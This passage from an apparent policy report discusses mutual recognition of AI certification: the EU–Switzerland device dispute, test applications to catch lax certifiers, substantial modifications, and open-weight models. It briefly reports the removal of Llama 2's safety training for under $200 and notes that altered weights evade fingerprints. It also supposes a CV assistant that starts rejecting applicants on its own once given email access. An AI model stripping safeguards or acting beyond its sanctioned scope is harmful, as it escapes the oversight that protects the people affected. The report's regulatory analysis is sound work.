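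In March the EU had offered to keep existing certificates valid until May 2024 at the latest, but the two sides reached no deal. From 26 May, the EU no longer accepted certificates from Swiss bodies, even those issued years earlier. Swiss manufacturers also had to appoint a representative in the EU and change their labels. RAPS reports that Switzerland's industry association estimated the cost to its members at 114 million Swiss francs at first and 75 million a year afterwards. That comes to 489 million over five years, though the estimate came from an industry that wanted the dispute settled.

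Switzerland depended on the EU more than the EU depended on Switzerland. The EU took 46 per cent of Switzerland's medical device exports and supplied 54 per cent of its imports, while Switzerland took 5 per cent of the EU's exports and supplied 10 per cent of its imports (GMP Compliance's *EU-Switzerland*). Switzerland kept accepting existing EU certificates on its own initiative, which was sensible because its hospitals needed the devices. Recognition for diagnostic tests lapsed a year later.

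A pacemaker that was safe on 25 May was just as safe the next day, though the EU had a fair argument that firms with full access to its market should compete under the same rules.

An AI agreement could require a year's notice before a member ends recognition for reasons other than safety, and keep existing certificates valid for a fixed period after that. These clauses would not have been enough for Switzerland, because the EU did not formally cancel the old agreement but passed a new law that the agreement didn't cover. AI rules change often, so an agreement should also extend recognition to a replacement law for, say, two years while the parties update the text. If the new law adds a safety check, foreign laboratories could do that check separately during this time.

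Such clauses provide more time, but the larger side keeps its leverage because it can still give notice. The Toronto company could protect itself by choosing a laboratory that also has an approved branch in the EU.

### When a certifier fails

Regulators need a way to find weak certifiers before they cause harm. Peer audits by experts from other members show whether a certifier's staff are competent, but the staff will work more carefully than usual while auditors are watching.

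Regulators could also test certifiers by submitting applications for systems with known faults. In 2012, journalists from the *BMJ* and *The Daily Telegraph* tested European certifiers this way, using an invented hip implant modelled on one that its maker had recalled. A Slovak certifier was prepared to approve it.

Suppose regulators send each certifier ten faulty AI systems and investigate any certifier that passes three or more. A certifier that passes 30 per cent of faulty systems would have about a 62 per cent chance of being investigated, compared with about 1 per cent for one that passes 5 per cent. The main difficulty is making the ten false applications convincing enough that the certifier does not recognise them as tests.

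A government may hesitate to punish a certifier that employs people in its own country. Article 37 of the AI Act therefore lets the Commission investigate doubts about a notified body's competence, and suspend or withdraw its designation if the member state fails to act. A coalition without a central authority would have to let each member stop accepting new certificates from a certifier it doubts.

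It would also need rules for the old ones. The table shows the AI Act's approach, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 36*.

| Event | What happens to existing certificates |
|---|---|
| Notified body plans to close | It gives a year's notice; certificates may last nine months after it closes if another body takes responsibility, and that body must reassess the systems in that time |
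| Authority suspends or restricts the body | They stay valid if the authority confirms within a month that they pose no risk and sets a timetable for repairs, or if a competent body goes on monitoring them |
| Authority withdraws the body's designation | They last nine months if an authority finds no risk and another body takes over immediately; authorities may extend this by three months at a time |
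| Body issued a certificate wrongly | The authority requires the body to suspend or withdraw it |

These rules protect customers who depend on a system, but they work only if other certifiers have time to take over. If a failed certifier leaves 600 certificates and the others can together reassess 20 a month, the work will take two and a half years, while the Act gives the new body 12 months after a withdrawal. A coalition should therefore avoid letting one certifier dominate a field, and reassess the riskiest systems first.

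### Systems that change after certification

Even a carefully issued certificate can become worthless when the provider updates its system. Certificates for uses such as biometric identification last up to four years, according to the European Commission's *Article 44*, so a system that changes weekly could go through about 208 versions under one certificate.

Under the AI Act, a system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, which is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, applies this definition to a retailer's tool for ranking applicants for shop jobs. If the retailer also starts using the tool to choose employees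 for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds analysis of applicants' videos, the change is probably substantial.

Other changes are harder to classify:

- the retailer retrains the tool on the latest twelve months of applications
- it lowers the score needed for the shortlist, using the vendor's own settings
- the vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside the tool with a newer one

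Lowering the required score changes who gets an interview and can alter the gap between men and women, without any change to the model. Replacing the model could change almost everything the tool does while its screens look the same.

CERRE also describes a hospital where one system's estimate of a patient's risk feeds into two others, which advise on anaesthetics and watch for complications. An update makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients. The provider had planned for the update, so it is unlikely to count as a substantial modification. But the other two systems may now receive estimates unlike those they were tested on and become less reliable. Certifiers who assess each product separately would miss this, so the hospital should test the whole chain after every important update.

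Who classifies a change depends on who made the first assessment. If a notified body certified the system, the provider must tell it about any planned change that could affect compliance. The body then decides whether the change needs a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. For a self-assessed hiring tool, the provider decides. An employer or other outsider that makes a substantial modification becomes the new provider and takes on the provider's duties. Under the July 2026 amendments, the original provider must then supply the necessary documentation, information about known faults and technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. These duties, like the other high-risk rules, will apply from December 2027 for uses such as hiring.

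Regulators can renew certificates in several ways. Full reassessment every year is simple, but at 30,000 euros each time it would cost a firm 120,000 euros over four years. Supplements are cheaper because the EU's general product guidance, which CERRE cites, does not require firms to repeat tests on parts that a change does not affect. A single full assessment plus two supplements a year, at 6,000 euros each, would cost the firm 78,000 euros over the same four years.

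Firms can avoid many of these reviews by declaring changes in advance. The Toronto company could plan to retrain its tool every month and commit to keeping women's selection rate at 90 per cent or more of men's. An update that produced a ratio of 92 per cent would fall within the plan, while one that produced 84 per cent would need a new assessment. Certifiers should accept only plans with measurable limits, because a plan that covered "any retraining" would exempt updates from review however much they changed the tool's results.

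New tools can alter a system even more than retraining. An assistant that summarises CVs may start to contact and reject applicants once it has access to email. CERRE finds the Act poorly suited to agents that move into a high-risk use through their own behaviour, because its rules depend on a person having changed the system's purpose. A certificate for an agent should therefore list the tools and permissions it covers, and lapse when someone adds a tool or permission that can affect people's rights or safety.

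Countries may also disagree about whether an update is substantial. The certifier that issued the certificate should decide first and send its reasons to the others, who could then suspend the new version in their own markets.

### Models that nobody can recall

A company that offers a model only over the internet can withdraw a dangerous version within minutes. But if it publishes the weights, anyone who downloads them can keep using, changing and sharing them.

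In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues removed most of the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 chat models with less than 200 dollars' worth of computing. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes its provider only after using more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Removing safeguards normally takes far less than that, so the person who does it would not usually become the provider.

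Withdrawing the certificate still has some effect. Hosting sites can remove the model, cloud companies can refuse to run it, and regulators can order businesses to stop using it. Fingerprints help find exact copies, but a trivial change to the weights produces a new fingerprint. None of these measures will stop a criminal who runs the model on private computers.

Before a model's weights are published, certifiers should therefore test what it can do with its safeguards removed and tools added, because somebody will probably make those changes. A developer could also offer the model as an online service for a few months and publish the weights only if no serious problem appears. Waiting would delay researchers and small firms that benefit from open models, so it is easier to justify for models with dangerous abilities than for a small translation model.

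### Races to the bottom and the top

Critics of mutual recognition fear that countries will compete for business by lowering their standards. The history of product regulation gives them some support, mainly because certifiers differ in how strictly they apply the same rules. The Slovak certifier worked under the same European law as stricter ones. In Gujarat, all auditors measured against the same pollution limits, but those whom the factories chose and paid were much more likely to falsely report compliance.

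Trade has sometimes made rules stricter. More than a dozen American states have adopted California's limits on car emissions, and carmakers have often found it cheaper to build to the stricter standard than to make two versions. The political scientist David Vogel called this the "California effect". After the 737 MAX crashes, EASA's demands also raised safety beyond Europe. AirlineRatings' *European safety agency gives green light to 737 MAX* reports that Boeing agreed, at EASA's insistence, to work on further improvements after the aircraft returned to service.

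Both effects can occur under the same agreement. Almost all mutual recognition agreements keep the importing country's rules, so a certifier cannot offer customers a weaker standard. It can still attract them by checking less thoroughly, which outsiders are less likely to notice than a change in the law. The risk would be greater if countries also accepted each other's AI rules, because governments could then compete openly by requiring less.

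Buyers can counteract weak certification when they can judge quality for themselves. In 1987 the European Court of Justice made Germany admit foreign beers that did not meet its purity law, yet most German brewers kept to the old recipe because customers valued it. Job applicants, by contrast, cannot choose a fairer AI hiring tool.

A coalition can check its own records for signs of a race to the bottom. If one of ten certifiers handles 10 per cent of applications before recognition begins and 40 per cent a year later, it may be faster or cheaper. If it also refuses far fewer systems than the others, regulators should send it some faulty ones as a test.
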